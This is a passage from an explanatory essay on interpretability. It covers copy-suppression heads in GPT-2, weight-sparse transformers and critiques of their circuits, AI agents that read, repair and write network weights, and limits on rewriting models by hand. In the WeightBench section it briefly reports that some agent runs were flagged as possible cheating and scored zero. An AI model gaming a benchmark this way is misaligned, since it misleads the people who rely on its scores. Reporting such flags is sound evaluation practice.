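Another approach is to leave most of a language model unchanged and test a rule for a single part. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Earlier layers sometimes predict a word merely because it has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for predicting it again, which helps the model predict "war".

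In the notation of the induction circuit, where $t_k$ marks token *k* and $u_k$ raises the score for predicting it, the rule gives the matrices

$$W_Q^T W_K = \mu \sum_k u_k\, t_k^T, \qquad W_O W_V = -\gamma \sum_k u_k\, t_k^T$$

The head matches the token the model is about to predict (the query) to an earlier token (the key), then subtracts that token from the prediction. The two matrices differ only in strength and sign.

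McDougall and colleagues filtered the trained head's output instead of writing new matrices. From each earlier position, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the score of the token at that position, and only for the 5% of positions whose tokens the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with its average. On ordinary text, the filtered head had 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions, on a scale where replacing the whole output with its average scores 0%. That is high for such a simple rule applied to all kinds of text. But the filter takes the strength of each suppression from the trained weights, so a head written from the formulas could well score lower.

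The formulas also require more than one head can represent. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, but a head compares queries and keys in a space of 64 dimensions, so the vectors for different tokens have to overlap. Someone writing the weights by hand would have to decide which tokens may interfere with one another, because the rule doesn't specify this. One head has only about 197,000 of the model's 124 million parameters.

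Later work has produced longer lists of rules. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked in GPT-2 small for rules such as "a Canadian city earlier in the text, then 'speaks', makes 'English' more likely". About 100 such rules gave a good description of most of the features they studied. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features also involved exceptions, such as the rule above not applying to Montreal. People who look only at texts that activate a feature tend to miss exceptions, because these texts don't contain them.

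### Training networks with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the problem easier by changing how they train the network. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest networks kept about one weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still does the task when everything else is fixed at its average. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same loss.

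One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and it needs only nine weights, which someone could write by hand in a few minutes. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 0.15. In a list inside a list, two open brackets in ten tokens would average 0.2, and the network would close both. After 20 tokens the average would be 0.1, and the network would close only one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed that the complete network makes it on long lists.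 They also made the network close a simple list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above it. These predictions are strong evidence that the network counts this way.

Some circuits hold up less well. Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar networks on simple stories and reproduced the main result, that sparse networks tend to have smaller circuits. He then tested whether the search finds what the network does. In one test, he ran it on a nonsensical task: continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes.

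Other circuits used the network's parts in new ways. One attention head attended mainly to the person's name in the full network but evenly to everything in the circuit, and some neurons responded to different things. Drori also ran one search 100 times, using only sentences in which a man and a woman appear. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the original network was right on 81% of those sentences. Those circuits picked the opposite gender to the second name, which gives the right answer on the sentences used in the search.

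Drori concluded that the search method is flawed, but said his results had little bearing on sparse training itself. He had also set the unused parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and he later suspected that setting them to their averages, as OpenAI did, would have been more faithful. One commenter found his examples of neurons changing roles convincing but was surprised by the effect of zeroing, having generally seen the opposite in their own experiments. Another, who had met the same problem with a different method, suggested a stricter test in which an adversary removes whichever unused parts do the most harm, rather than all of them being removed. A circuit that depends on a convenient combination of removals would then fail.

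For the rewriting test, a small circuit with readable weights is therefore only a candidate, and the drop-in test is still needed to show that the complete network uses it. Sparse training also doesn't explain the models people actually use. The OpenAI researchers estimate that it takes 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary network of similar ability. They began to link the two kinds of network by training a sparse one alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their layers. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse network and translated the change, the ordinary network became more likely to pick the other mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

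### Language models that read and write weights

If rewriting a large model takes too much labour for people, AI systems might do some of it. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra can work on the weights of other networks without training them. Shown only the 17,253 weights of a small network, it recognised that the network played the video game Breakout. It also wrote game-playing networks that beat networks trained for 100 million steps. According to Ahmed's summary, it wrote a Go-playing network with about 1.5 million parameters.

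Astra's best-known result is a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it hits the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in two layers. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) that changing 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the limit from 93% to 33.1%. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, because its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. The repair removed an obstacle to abilities Qwen already had, but it is far from explaining how Qwen does mathematics.

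In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the MIT team for releasing complete logs but notes that the eight experiments vary in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested such skills more systematically, with 42 tasks and limits on how often an AI agent could run the network it was working on. A perfect score is 1, and damage to the network's other abilities lowers the score.

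| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a network's properties from its weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Telling impossible edits from hard ones | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Claude's 0.49 for recognising impossible edits is about what guessing would give. No agent's fixes for faulty language models came close to those that training can find. The scores are lower bounds because runs the software flagged as possible cheating counted as zero and nobody had reviewed them yet. Each task used only one random seed, and each agent tried it only once or twice.

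Agents have had their best results in reading and writing small networks. The rewriting test requires both, but a high score on each doesn't show that an agent can combine them. Agents usually write networks from rules they already know. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* suggests that they first work out a solution in symbols and then express it as weights, and calls the results "programs in network form". The games in that paper were unpublished, but the agents were given the rules. To rewrite a trained circuit, an agent would first have to find the rules in the weights.

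Reading weights seems to work less well when the network is less familiar. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy and did not let it run any code. Claude mistook it for a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly linked a greenish feature to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees. Claude said it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between, where a circuit's method would be. It might have done better with code to trace the signals, which Ahmed lists as an experiment still to do.

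Agents can also write larger systems if some of the numbers are learned from data. Mehta and colleagues had an agent write image features that predict activity in the human visual cortex. Its 865-line program has 14 kinds of computation, including edge filters and a measure of how quickly a contour changes direction, which are similar to parts of the curve circuit. Training then fitted the last layer, which maps the features to brain recordings. On a second set of recordings from early visual areas, the predictions correlated with the data at 0.443, compared with 0.400 for the best of seven older hand-designed models. New agent sessions given only a 185-word summary rebuilt the program, with accuracy on the original recordings falling from 0.488 to 0.451.

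### What is impractical and what is impossible

Labour is a practical obstacle. Several researchers spent months on ten curve detectors, which is too slow for a network with a trillion parameters. Agents work much faster, and Mehta and colleagues put the cost of all their experiments at about $17,500. That mainly paid for writing weights, though, and nobody has shown that agents can reliably find the algorithm in a circuit that people haven't already explained.

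Some of a network's numbers can't be predicted from a theory, even in principle. A language doesn't determine which unrelated features will share a direction, just as addition didn't determine the five frequencies of the modular-addition transformer. For a drop-in test, whoever writes the weights has to take such choices from the original network.

Mathematicians can prove a limit on how much a list of facts can be shortened. There are $2^n$ possible lists of *n* yes-or-no answers, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ descriptions that are at least 11 bits shorter than such a list, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by even 11 bits. Real facts are not random, and some follow from others, but a rewrite has to include in full whatever can't be shortened this way. This sets a minimum length for a rewrite but doesn't prevent anyone from writing it.

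No one yet knows whether the rest of a large model follows rules that a person could state. The OpenAI researchers concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Turner and colleagues' count of tens of millions of helpful weights is consistent with this, but the count depends on the tokens and features used as units. Better units could reduce it, but no one has found them or proved that they don't exist.
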